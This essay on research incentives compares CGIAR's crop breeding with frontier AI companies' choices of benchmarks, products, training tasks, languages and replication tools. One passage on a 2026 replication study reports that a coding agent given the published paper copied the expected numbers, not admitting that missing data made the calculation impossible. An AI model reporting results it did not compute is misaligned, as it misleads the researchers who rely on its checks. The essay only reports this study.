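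Donors created CGIAR in 1971 to fund such centres jointly. It now has 15 centres and more than 9,000 staff, according to Food Tank's *The climate is changing and science has answers* (2025). The centres share varieties and breeding material with national research institutes, which adapt them and release them to farmers. The centres don't need to recover their costs from seed sales, so they benefit when farmers save seed and pass it on, which spreads the varieties further.

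Crop research for poor farmers began with wheat, rice and maize because so many people ate them and because governments feared famine in Asia. Breeders elsewhere had also already done much of the science. For example, the gene that shortened the wheat came from a Japanese variety. Centres for cassava, sorghum, millet and beans followed, but their breeders had much less earlier research to build on, so useful varieties took longer. CGIAR's advisers later used a rule of thumb that favoured crops that were already large. It gave each crop a share of the research budget equal to its share of the value of production, and the advisers then adjusted that share for poverty and other goals.

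CGIAR now divides much of its unrestricted money among programmes according to how much each should contribute to its goals by 2040 (CGIAR, 2025). But donors had earmarked 52% of the programme money in the first 2026 budget, so their preferences matter as much as the formula. CGIAR has also told its funders that it is concentrating its work on fewer countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia (CGIAR, 2026).

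The returns on this research have been high. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) estimated that the new crop varieties raised yields in developing countries by 44% between 1965 and 2010, and that a ten-year delay would have left those countries' income per person 17% lower in 2010. *Payoffs to a Half Century of CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2022) estimated that the benefits of CGIAR's work were about ten times its cost. These estimates may be too high if researchers prefer to evaluate successful projects. As with neglected diseases, the next dollar may also earn less than the average.

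Supporters sometimes claim more than this. The Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026) says the centres played a key part in doubling rice yields and tripling wheat and maize yields, and that productivity would otherwise be "a fraction of current levels". A 44% gain implies that yields would be about 30% lower without the new varieties, and national breeding programmes deserve some of the credit for those varieties.

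### What the centres missed

Africa gained much less from the Green Revolution than Asia did. Evenson and Gollin (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution*, found that modern varieties covered about 80% of the crop area in Asia by 1998 but only about 27% in sub-Saharan Africa. In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders tried to save time by introducing varieties from Asia and Latin America to Africa, but many didn't suit local conditions. Adoption picked up in the 1980s, when breeders began to produce varieties for Africa. Unsuitable seed was only part of the problem, because African farmers also had less irrigation and paid more for fertiliser.

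Moscona and Sastry found the same pattern in their pest data. Places gained less from the Green Revolution when their pests differed more from those around the centres that bred the varieties. The centres did not need to make a profit, yet their technology still worked best in places like those where they developed it. Public funding can pay for research that no company would do, but breeders still have to develop and test crops in the places that need them.

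Many critics object to the environmental damage. The new varieties needed fertiliser, which polluted rivers, and often irrigation, which drained groundwater. In parts of India, wheat and rice also displaced more nutritious pulses. CGIAR accepts much of this criticism. Its *SC24 Chair’s Summary* (2026) acknowledges that the Green Revolution made billions of people food secure "at a high cost to planetary and human health".

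Higher yields did spare land that farmers would otherwise have cleared, though far less than early supporters claimed. Stevenson and colleagues (2013) estimated that without the new varieties, the world would have had 18 to 27 million more hectares of cropland in 2004, including about 2 million hectares cleared from forest. Sparing land also doesn't restore depleted groundwater. The evidence on health is more favourable. *Health Impacts of the Green Revolution* (von der Goltz and colleagues, 2020) used data on about 600,000 births to estimate that modern varieties reduced infant deaths by 2.4 to 5.3 per 100 births.

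Critics also argue that the gains went to farmers who already had good land. Farmers with irrigation did adopt the new varieties first, and those in dry areas sometimes lost out as grain prices fell. But poor people spend much of their income on food, and many buy more food than they sell, so cheaper grain helped them even if they grew none of the new varieties.

A report by the Crawford Fund, which supports CGIAR, criticises its governance costs, constant reorganisations and weaker accountability to farmers. Central functions account for $44.1 million of the first 2026 budget, or 20% of the pooled money. But most of CGIAR's funding goes directly to projects instead of through the pool, and CGIAR expected $780 million in direct funding in 2025. If direct funding is similar in 2026, central functions would take under 5% of the total. The time scientists lose to reorganisation doesn't appear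 in budgets and may be the bigger loss. Ismahane Elouafi, CGIAR's executive managing director, seems to agree with part of the criticism, writing in *EMD Update* (2026) that CGIAR must become "smaller in bureaucracy".

### CGIAR's funding in 2026

CGIAR's total funding in 2023 was still below its 2014 level, even before adjusting for inflation, according to CGIAR (2024). It was then aiming for $2 billion a year by 2030. In 2025 the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID. The agency had been giving about $150 million a year to agricultural science at universities, companies and international centres, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *With indiscriminate cuts to food programs* (2026). *America's Retreat From Agricultural Science* (Alcorn, 2026) reports that other donors also cut back and that CIMMYT lost roughly 40% of its budget. Another centre, the Alliance of Bioversity International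 and CIAT, took in $177 million in 2025 and spent $188 million.

The pooled money for CGIAR's research programmes has since recovered somewhat. Milach and Sundstrom (2026), in *2025–30 Science & Innovation Portfolio*, give these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Programme | 2025 | First budget for 2026 | Expected for 2026, as of April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop breeding | 36.0 | 21.6 | 35.3 |
| Genebanks, which store seeds and other plant material | 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
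| Sustainable farming | 25.1 | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Animal and aquatic foods | 19.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| All 13 programmes | 219.6 | 176.9 | 229.1 |

The 2026 total is still well below both the average for 2022 to 2024 and the $289 million that CGIAR had expected for 2025. Donors earmarked $46.4 million of the $52.1 million increase since the first budget, so breeding recovered but sustainable farming did not. Elouafi calls long-term funding "the most significant structural risk".

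Unstable funding especially damages crop research, because a breeder may need ten seasons to produce a variety. The Pulitzer Center reports that Kansas State University kept its federal money for research on climate-resilient cereals, but only from year to year. The program's former interim director credited a Kansas senator with protecting the budget.

Temporary funding could be enough in some cases. *Agricultural Productivity Differences and Directed Technical Change* (Tanabe, 2026) describes a vicious circle in which local varieties fall behind, farmers abandon them, and the market for improving them shrinks further. In Tanabe's model, a temporary research subsidy rebuilds that market and permanently redirects innovation. India's pearl millet fits this account, since companies took up breeding after public researchers made the first hybrids. But decades of public research on cassava have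 produced better varieties without creating a large private breeding industry, probably because farmers can replant the stems for free. A temporary subsidy seems likely to have lasting effects only where a company can later charge for the product.

### Whether AI models transfer better than seeds

Developers train general-purpose AI models on text from much of the world and can copy them at almost no cost. A farmer can also describe local conditions to a model but can't change a seed's genes after buying it. These are good reasons to expect that AI designed for rich users will lose less of its usefulness than seed does when it reaches poor ones.

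Crop research for poor farmers could lose a good deal if AI development follows market demand. A model will give poor advice about a district's soil if nobody has measured that soil, and its developer may never notice if all its tests come from paying customers elsewhere. CGIAR has tested AI-assisted fertiliser advice in five African countries and reports that it could raise yields in Ethiopia by 16–25%. That advice is specific to each site, so someone has to collect local data for it. Price may also keep farmers from using AI tools. SciDev.Net's *Big tech ‘leave poor farmers sidelined’ in AI revolution* (2026) describes a report in which the campaigning expert panel IPES-Food argues that agricultural and technology companies are pricing smallholders out.

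Acemoglu (2022) argues that the push toward automation also makes new technology less suitable for developing countries. A tool that saves an hour of work is worth much less where wages are low.

Researchers could measure the loss in accuracy much as Moscona and Sastry measured it for seed, by giving one model the same task, such as diagnosing a crop disease, in different places and comparing the results. If the loss is small, poor farmers will get most of the benefit from products built for richer users. If it is large, someone will have to pay for local data and testing, as the CGIAR centres did for crops, unless newer models reduce the loss without that work.

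## What frontier AI companies build and test for

AI companies don't publish how much they spend on making their models better at law, nursing or farm advice. Outsiders have to infer it from the tests that measure progress, the products that earn money and the training material that companies buy. Most of this evidence suggests that software engineering has been the main target so far. It is less clear whether this is because programming sells well, because computers can check much of it, or because AI companies need a lot of it themselves.

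### Agent benchmarks and the American labour market

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in steps, such as clicking through a website or editing files. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work Americans do, as described in O\*NET, a government database covering 1,016 occupations.

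Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5, to sort the tasks by job family and by skill. To save money, they sorted only a sample of 10,288, drawing tasks from each benchmark until further ones stopped adding new categories. Two people checked 90 of the results, with an agreement rate of about 90%. The team then compared the number of tasks in each job family with the number of people who work in it and with their total pay.

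An overwhelming share of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, and most of those were programming. By the team's count, this job family has only 7.6% of American employment. Other families also do most of their work on computers but hardly appear in the benchmarks:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
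| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The 7.6% is probably too high, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts computing and mathematical jobs at about 3.5% of employment. The difference may arise because O\*NET splits some of these jobs into several entries that share one employment figure. If so, the mismatch is larger than the study reports.

Personal care work also gets little attention, perhaps because it pays poorly. Low pay can't explain why management work is neglected too, since American managers together earned about two and a half times as much as computing and mathematical workers did in 2023, according to the Bureau's figures.

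Two of the 41 skills, getting information and working with computers, dominate the benchmarks. They account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, after weighting by how much each skill matters in each job. An even split among the 41 skills would give each one 2.4%, so these shares are about average rather than unusually low. It is more telling that the benchmarks barely cover dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

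Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" explains the pattern better than economic value does. Researchers can describe a programming task in a paragraph and score it by running the code. A manager's goals are often vague, and the results of a decision may take months to appear.

### From benchmarks to company effort

The study measures what benchmark writers do, and most of them work at universities. They have little money to pay lawyers or executives to grade answers, so convenience probably matters more to them than to a company with billions in revenue. Companies compete over public benchmark scores, but they also run private tests and drop public ones that stop being useful. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that OpenAI no longer reports its scores on SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding test.

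Counting tasks also gives some benchmarks disproportionate weight. ColBench, whose tasks are generated automatically, supplied 860 of the 10,288 tasks in the sample, while the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, supplied nine. A company might learn more from those nine than from the 860, and a single task that an expert writes and grades can cost more than hundreds of generated ones.

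Wang and colleagues didn't measure how easy each kind of work is to check, so they couldn't test convenience against other explanations. They also note that programming skill can help agents work in many other fields. For example, an agent that can write a short program can clean up an accountant's spreadsheet. Some of the effort they count as programming will therefore benefit other occupations.

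### How OpenAI chose occupations for GDPval

OpenAI took a different approach with GDPval, a benchmark it published in 2025. Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60% of tasks involve no physical work. The 44 occupations they chose include lawyers, nurses, property managers and software developers, and together pay about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work.

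These choices are direct evidence that at least one frontier company wants to know how its models perform on work that accounts for a large share of wages. GDPval is also much broader than most benchmarks. Although OpenAI published only 220 of the 1,320 tasks, Wang and colleagues found that these covered 11 of the 23 job families and 24 of the 41 skills. None of the other 42 benchmarks they examined covered more job families or more skills.

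Checking such a wide range of work was expensive. Other professionals compared each AI answer with a human one without knowing which was which, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. Two experts still agreed only about 71% of the time. OpenAI paid for this anyway, so a company that sees enough money in a type of work will test AI on it even when the results are hard to check.

Wages are a reasonable guide to what employers might pay, but a poor guide to social value. GDPval covers only American sectors and weights occupations by pay, so it would exclude advice for a Kenyan maize farmer however many people that advice helped. GDPval also measures how well models perform rather than how much OpenAI spends to improve them, so OpenAI could test its models on nursing tasks without spending much to make them better at nursing.

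### What customers pay for and what they use

Anthropic's finances show demand more clearly. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) analyzes the prospectus that the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to the analysis, Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The prospectus describes three main products. The Claude Platform lets other companies build software on Anthropic's models, Claude Code writes and tests programs, and Claude Cowork does office work.

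An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest driver of the company's growth. In February 2026 it was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, out of $14 billion for Anthropic as a whole, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). That is about 18%, but the full share for programming must have been higher, because companies such as Cursor also pay to use Claude in their own coding tools. PitchBook credits Anthropic with 54% of the business market for AI coding and warns that its dependence on coding is a risk.

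Office workers who don't write code bring in much less revenue, averaging under $75 a month on Anthropic's business plan, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and nearly 2,000 customers each pay at least $1 million a year, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

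The share of AI use that involves programming varies widely between products and groups of customers. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere found that only 4.2% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans concerned programming, and that most messages had nothing to do with work. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 put computing and mathematical tasks at 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of traffic from customers that connect their own software to Claude. If companies aimed to serve the largest number of people, they would put more effort into everyday advice and writing, and less into code. Their emphasis on code fits a market in which a programmer's employer will pay far more than a typical consumer.

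But revenue also depends partly on what companies have already built. Office workers may spend little on Claude because Anthropic built a good tool for programmers first. The early record of Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, suggests that the lack of a suitable product was part of the reason. Anthropic released a preview in January 2026, and Rijo reports that people took it up faster than they had taken up Claude Code at the same stage. Research on drug sales also has to separate demand from the effects of past development. Acemoglu and Linn did this by using changes in demand caused by the ageing of the population. Nobody has found a similar outside influence on demand for AI.

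Lorica suggests that programming is a special market because companies may want more software when it gets cheaper to write. By contrast, an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims, so it may just spend less on processing them. Lorica also warns that the first buyers of a new product often differ from later ones, and that programmers have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

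### The training tasks that laboratories buy

Frontier companies now do much of their training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Code can be scored with tests that run in seconds, and mathematics problems with a known answer are also easy to score. Companies, like academics, therefore care about whether a task is easy to check, because easy checking lowers the cost of development.

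Easy checking also makes a product easier to sell. A programmer, for example, can run the code and see whether it works. Because easy checking both raises the margin and lowers the development cost, it is hard to tell how much of AI coding's success comes from demand and how much from being easy to check.

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model can practise. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to help train its AI to build financial models. When no program can score the work, an expert can list the points a good answer must include, and another AI model can grade attempts against that list.

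These purchases suggest that companies can often pay to make answers checkable. Suppose an expert at $150 an hour needs ten hours to write one training task and its grading list. A thousand tasks would then cost $1.5 million, a tiny sum for a company with Anthropic's revenue. A thousand might not be enough, and a grading list can't show whether a manager's decision turns out well two years later. But if experts in a field can recognise a good answer and companies still haven't bought training tasks there, the reason is more likely a shortage of paying customers than the difficulty of checking.

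Banking fits this account, since bankers earn a lot and their employers would pay for software that saves their time. The two reports cover only a few purchases, though, and are more than a year old. Companies keep most of these contracts secret, so outsiders can't tell what share of the money goes to code, finance or medicine.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts without a buyer

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with results on hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release seems to contradict the idea that companies work only on what someone will pay for, since few people would pay for a proof in topology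 and anyone can use a published one for free.

The release was cheap, however. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer plan (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). OpenAI has charged $200 a month for that plan. Even if three hours cost the full $200 and every failed attempt took as long as a success, trying all 4,000 problems would have cost about $800,000. Training the model cost vastly more, but OpenAI could expect to recover that money from products. The manuscripts were largely a by-product of a general model, so they don't show that OpenAI would invest heavily in work that nobody buys.

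OpenAI still chose mathematics over other inexpensive work it could have done for free. Prestige is one likely reason, since solving open problems impresses investors, customers and the researchers OpenAI wants to hire. But a company interested only in prestige could have published a few famous, carefully checked results and avoided the errors that came with releasing hundreds. By October 8, OpenAI had revised more than a dozen manuscripts and removed three over a sign error, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026).

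The project was practical because its results could be checked. A mathematician can translate a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step, and AI can now do much of the translation. OpenAI had done this for 300 main results from the 719 remaining manuscripts, but it didn't require a complete machine check before releasing the others. Mathematicians had to find the errors in those, and many told The Verge that the release was overwhelming.

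OpenAI seems most likely to have run the model on so many problems to test its general ability. An open problem has no answer in the training data to copy, it can require long chains of reasoning, and experts can judge a proposed proof. A company can therefore learn a lot from 4,000 attempts about whether its next model can handle difficult work. OpenAI had earlier paid the research group Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. It would have had little reason to do that if its only interest in mathematics were selling to mathematicians. Prestige helps explain why it published the results of these attempts.

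If that is right, mathematics gets attention because it helps companies build models they can sell for other work. Few neglected applications have this advantage. A test of crop advice in Malawi might reveal little about a model's general reasoning, and checking the answers would require local experts and field trials.

### Technology-push and the narrowing of AI research

Economists have long argued over whether new technology follows demand (demand-pull) or creates it (technology-push). Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, compared the two in 307 American manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012.

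Hötte linked the industries by the goods they sold to one another and by the patents they cited. An industry counted as an important source of knowledge for another if it received at least 5% of the other's citations. When patenting grew in an industry's sources of knowledge, the industry later patented more and its sales also grew faster. Growth in sales or in demand from customers did not lead to more innovation in the same way. Past patenting strongly predicted later patenting, which fits the path dependence in Acemoglu's model.

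This doesn't overturn the evidence from medicine, because Acemoglu and Linn could isolate demand better than Hötte could with ordinary sales. Hötte's data also cover only manufacturing, and patents miss much of the work of adapting and spreading a technology. In a 1988 study, Adam Jaffe concluded that he could not separate technology push from demand pull in his data.

Vivien Walsh's 1984 study of the chemical industry, which Hötte cites, may describe AI better. Walsh found that scientific breakthroughs first created new markets, and demand in those markets then led to smaller improvements. AI coding followed a similar course. Developers trained language models on internet text, which includes a huge amount of public code, and the models turned out to be able to program. Companies then found that programmers would pay for them and began to train models specifically for programming work. Public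 code gave programming a head start that had little to do with sales, and demand has since widened that lead.

AI research had started to concentrate before these products existed. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that the topics of AI papers posted online had stopped becoming more diverse in the 2010s as deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, took over. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and had more influence. Company researchers favoured methods that needed a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on AI's effects on society and on uses such as health.

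A study of companies' influence over AI research raised the concern that the field was committing too early to one approach. Deep learning has since produced models that can handle medicine, law and programming, so a narrow range of methods did not lead to an equally narrow range of uses. The study is still evidence that companies influenced AI research before chatbots, but it can't show which applications companies neglect today.

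### Demand, checkability and company mission

Demand seems to best explain how much companies spend once they know a product can work. Anthropic needs customers quickly because models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Lorica, and its computing contracts total nearly $800 billion. The relevant measure of demand is the money a tool can earn. The small number of management tasks in benchmarks suggests that total wages are a poor guide to those earnings.

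How easily answers can be checked probably explains most of the pattern in academic benchmarks and much of the early lead in programming and mathematics. It should matter less in well-paid professions as companies buy expert grading. Its importance may fall more slowly for work whose results take years to appear or depend on local conditions that nobody has measured.

A company's mission explains little about which applications it chooses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits it to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Almost any useful product fits that purpose. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they could choose some unprofitable work without outside shareholders'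 consent. The mission may have more influence on how cautiously Anthropic develops its models, including how much it spends on alignment research.

Programming also serves both a company's mission and its profits. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent commentator on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that helps build better AI. If so, a model that programs well would be valuable to Anthropic even without outside customers for coding. This internal demand doesn't appear in sales figures, and it makes programming a poor guide to how companies will treat other fields.

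The explanations lead to different predictions about the next few years. If checking has been the main obstacle, cheaper expert grading should bring more effort to legal work and management, and also to poorly paid work that experts can grade. If demand matters more, legal work and management will catch up but the poorly paid work will not. Repeating the count by Wang and colleagues on benchmarks from 2027 would be a useful start, and more informative if companies also disclosed what they spend on training tasks in each field.

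## Two likely gaps: languages of poorer countries and checks on published research

If companies follow expected sales, AI should lag in languages whose speakers are mostly poor and in work whose results nobody can sell. Yoruba and the checking of published research are useful test cases. More than 40 million people speak Yoruba, mostly in Nigeria, but few of them can pay much for AI. Governments, drug companies and universities could easily afford to find out which published studies are wrong, but each would rather use checks that someone else paid for.

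### Exam scores in African and South Asian languages

OpenAI hired professional translators to put MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, into 14 languages. In 2024 its GPT-4o model answered 89% of the questions correctly in English, 82% in Hindi and 62% in Yoruba. OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 gives scores of 90% in Hindi, 89% in Bengali, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba, against 91% in Spanish. Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern that year, with Claude Opus 4.1 reaching about 97% of its English score in Hindi, 96% in Bengali, 90% in Swahili and 80% in Yoruba.

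General progress therefore seems to have closed more than half of the gap for Yoruba in little over a year, and most of it for Hindi. The gap narrowed partly because a model that already gets nine in ten exam questions right in English has little room to improve in that language. But the error rate in Yoruba also halved, from 38% to 19%. The newest models probably do better still.

A translated American exam can overstate a model's abilities, though, because a model could do well on American law in Swahili and know little about Tanzanian law. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *Global MMLU* (2024) that 28% of the questions they examined depend on knowledge of a particular culture, and that about 85% of those needing geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe. In November 2025 OpenAI released IndQA, 2,278 questions about Indian life and culture that local experts wrote in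 12 languages. GPT-5 scored about 35%, but that score exaggerates the problem because OpenAI had kept only questions that its strongest models mostly failed.

OpenAI called India its second-largest market when it released IndQA. Indian users pay little each, but there are enough of them to attract a company's attention, which may be one reason Hindi is ahead of Yoruba. Another is the supply of text. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training, has more pages in Danish than in Hindi, though Hindi has about a hundred times as many speakers. It has far fewer pages in Yoruba than in either.

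### Why the same sentence can cost more

A language model processes text as tokens, which are fragments from a fixed list. Developers build the list by merging sequences of characters that occur often in a sample of text. If most of the sample is English, a common English word becomes a single token, while a Telugu word may break into many pieces. Developers charge business customers by the token, so a sentence in Telugu costs more than the same sentence in English.

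When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it published token counts for the same short greeting in 20 languages:

| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older token list (GPT-4) | 27 | 90 | 159 |
| Newer token list (GPT-4o) | 24 | 31 | 45 |

Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens. With the older list, processing the greeting a million times would cost $270 in English and $1,590 in Telugu, or 5.9 times as much. With the newer list, it would cost $240 in English and $450 in Telugu, or 1.9 times as much. OpenAI narrowed the gap mainly by doubling the length of the list, which made room for more fragments from other languages.

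Extra tokens also slow the answer and use up the limited amount of text a model can handle at once. *The Token Tax* (2025), by Jessica Lundin and colleagues, tested ten models in 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where words split into more tokens. Languages whose words split into more tokens also tend to have little training text, so it is hard to say how much of the lower accuracy comes from the splitting. The extra cost is now tiny for someone asking a few questions a day, but it matters more to a charity that answers millions of farmers' questions on a fixed budget.

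### Who pays for recordings

Many people who speak Yoruba or Hausa seldom write it, so they need software that understands speech. General progress in AI helps less with this because developers need recordings, preferably with transcripts, and the web has few in most African languages.

Charities, governments and some companies have begun to pay for speech recordings in the languages of poorer countries. African Next Voices, which the Gates Foundation supported with a $2.2 million grant, recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, collected more than 7,000 hours in 22 Indian languages. In 2025 Meta released free speech recognition software for more than 1,600 languages, after paying for new recordings in several hundred of them. The software got fewer than one character in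 ten wrong in 78% of the languages. That is accurate enough for searching a recording, but the software could still garble the name of a medicine.

If the Gates grant covered the whole cost, African Next Voices paid about $240 per hour of speech. Any frontier company could afford that. But rivals can use an open dataset too, so each company has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, even where it expects some sales. Users' low incomes and the difficulty of charging for data therefore both discourage companies from investing in these languages. Developers rarely say what they train on, so outsiders can't tell how much the public datasets have contributed to the better exam scores.

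### Why nobody pays to check published research

A false finding can misdirect policy and later research for years. Evidence that it is false is close to a pure public good, so whoever produces it cannot charge the people who benefit.

Universities and journals also have incentives not to fill the gap. Klemin (2025), in *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust*, describes how the institute's founder, the economist Abel Brodeur, kept getting zero for novelty when he applied to traditional funders. Journal editors gain little from discrediting a paper they published, and even a favourable check makes work for them, because someone has to settle disputes between the authors and the checkers.

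People do pay for checks when they are about to spend money based on a study. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, hired the institute to check research behind possible grants on immigration, public health and telecommunications. In its early days, the institute paid researchers $5,000 per study, which is small compared with the grants that can depend on a study. But this demand covers only a few studies, and it doesn't reflect a wider benefit. Researchers who expect a check are less likely to run ten versions of an analysis and publish the most flattering one.

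Checking by hand is also slow. The Multi100 project needed 507 analysts and several years to reanalyse 100 studies. In another large project, teams spent an average of 13 active days on each article, even though they had the original data and code.

### What AI systems can now check

The easiest way to check a published study is to rerun its code on its original data. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial coding agents the files from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93% of the 221 tasks right, and every task right in 78% of the papers. The figures for OpenAI's Codex were 62% and 36%. The best agent of 2024 had scored 19% on the hardest part of a different benchmark. Nearly all the tasks used code that people had already run successfully, so these scores don't measure how often published code works.

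The trial also showed how an agent can be a bad checker. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised all ten. When they also received the published paper, Claude Code's score on these tasks fell to 63%, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that it couldn't do the calculation.

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers but hid the results and original code, so the agents had to write the analysis themselves. Depending on the agent, 75% to 91% of the coefficients they produced had the same sign as the published ones, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". The largest group of errors came from papers that described their methods too vaguely or inaccurately, although another AI model made that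 diagnosis and people confirmed only about two-thirds of the causes it gave.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 180 studies. Where the model produced a usable estimate, it reached the published conclusion 80% of the time but came close to the published effect size only 24% of the time. For 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of cases, while the human analysts did so in 83%. The higher agreement doesn't show that the model is more accurate, since a good checker should disagree with a paper that is wrong. The model's estimates were also much closer to the original ones than to those of the human analysts.

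Holtdirk and colleagues stopped each run if it reached $5 in computing charges. With five runs per study, a check cost at most about $25, or 0.5% of the institute's early fee. The fee bought a more thorough check, and the $25 excludes the work of collecting the data and defining the claim, but computing is no longer the main expense.

It is harder to check whether a result survives other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents re-estimate the main result of 324 finance and accounting papers, typically in 192 different ways. On average, only 25% of these versions gave a statistically significant result in the published direction. But the agents reproduced only 42% of the published main estimates, and when they failed, it was usually because their sample differed from the original. A low percentage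 for a paper may therefore mean that its result is fragile or that the agents rebuilt its data badly.

AI can also look for mistakes using only a paper's text. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran a GPT-5 checker on 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.7 apparent mistakes in each, most of them minor. Experts examined 316 of these mistakes and confirmed 83%. The checker also found 60% of the errors the researchers had planted in their own papers. Serious errors seem harder to find. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of planted errors that undermine a paper's main claims, GPT-5 identified 39% when allowed ten guesses.

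None of this tests whether a finding holds for different people or in a different year. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes closer by giving agents new data for 19 papers, but people had found and prepared the data. If getting new data requires a new experiment, someone still has to run it.

Most of the money for this work comes from philanthropists and governments. Open Philanthropy supported Brodeur's institute and paid for the tests of AI replication that the Center for Open Science (COS) describes in *From Open Science to AI*. COS built these tests on earlier work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. There is some commercial interest too. Inherent Laboratories, a company that wants to build AI scientists, trained a model on tasks from 100 papers in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). Published results make good practice material because the answers are known. Such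 a company has a reason to get good at replication, but not to check the papers that matter most to the public.

### Preparing for Launch

*The Launch Sequence* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is a collection of 16 proposals for AI projects that companies are unlikely to build soon enough. In its introduction, *Preparing for Launch*, IFP argues that commercial incentives favour some uses of AI and delay others, especially public goods and risky research with high upfront costs. Its examples are replication, treatments that nobody can patent and basic neuroscience. IFP argues that the order in which AI's uses arrive can matter as much as which ones arrive, because early choices shape later ones. It makes a parallel argument about defences against AI's risks, including safety research, which it thought received only about $100 million a year.

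Most of this argument is about delay, so its strength depends on how long the delay would be and how much harm it would do. The essay cites an estimate by Jacob Trefethen, who makes grants in global health, that a list of achievable medical technologies could save 3.6 million lives a year. At that rate even a short delay would be terrible, but the list includes vaccines that need years of trials, and better AI incentives would shorten only part of that time.

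IFP also predicts that AI will advance fastest in fields where data are easy to process, answers are quick to verify and results are easy to use. Those conditions also attract companies, so work that meets them usually needs no help. Rerunning published analyses is an exception, because computers can do much of the checking but the work still depends on donors. This suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of buyers.

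In *The Replication Engine*, the collection's proposal on this subject, Brodeur and Bruno Barbarioli argue that no publisher will build a checking system alone because the benefits go to all of science. Under their plan, which IFP published, the US National Science Foundation would spend $10 million over three years on a system that reruns the analysis in each submitted paper and gives the paper a green, amber or red badge. It would cover 15,000 papers by the third year, at about $670 each. After that, publishers and universities would take over most of the cost.

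That last step is hard to reconcile with the argument for public money. If publishers won't pay now because others share the benefit, a successful pilot doesn't change their incentive. The proposal's answer is that journals will compete for credibility and that federal agencies will require badges from the researchers they fund. The requirement seems more likely to work than the competition. The essay also cites $28 billion a year spent on irreproducible preclinical research, but much of that is laboratory work, which software can't repeat.

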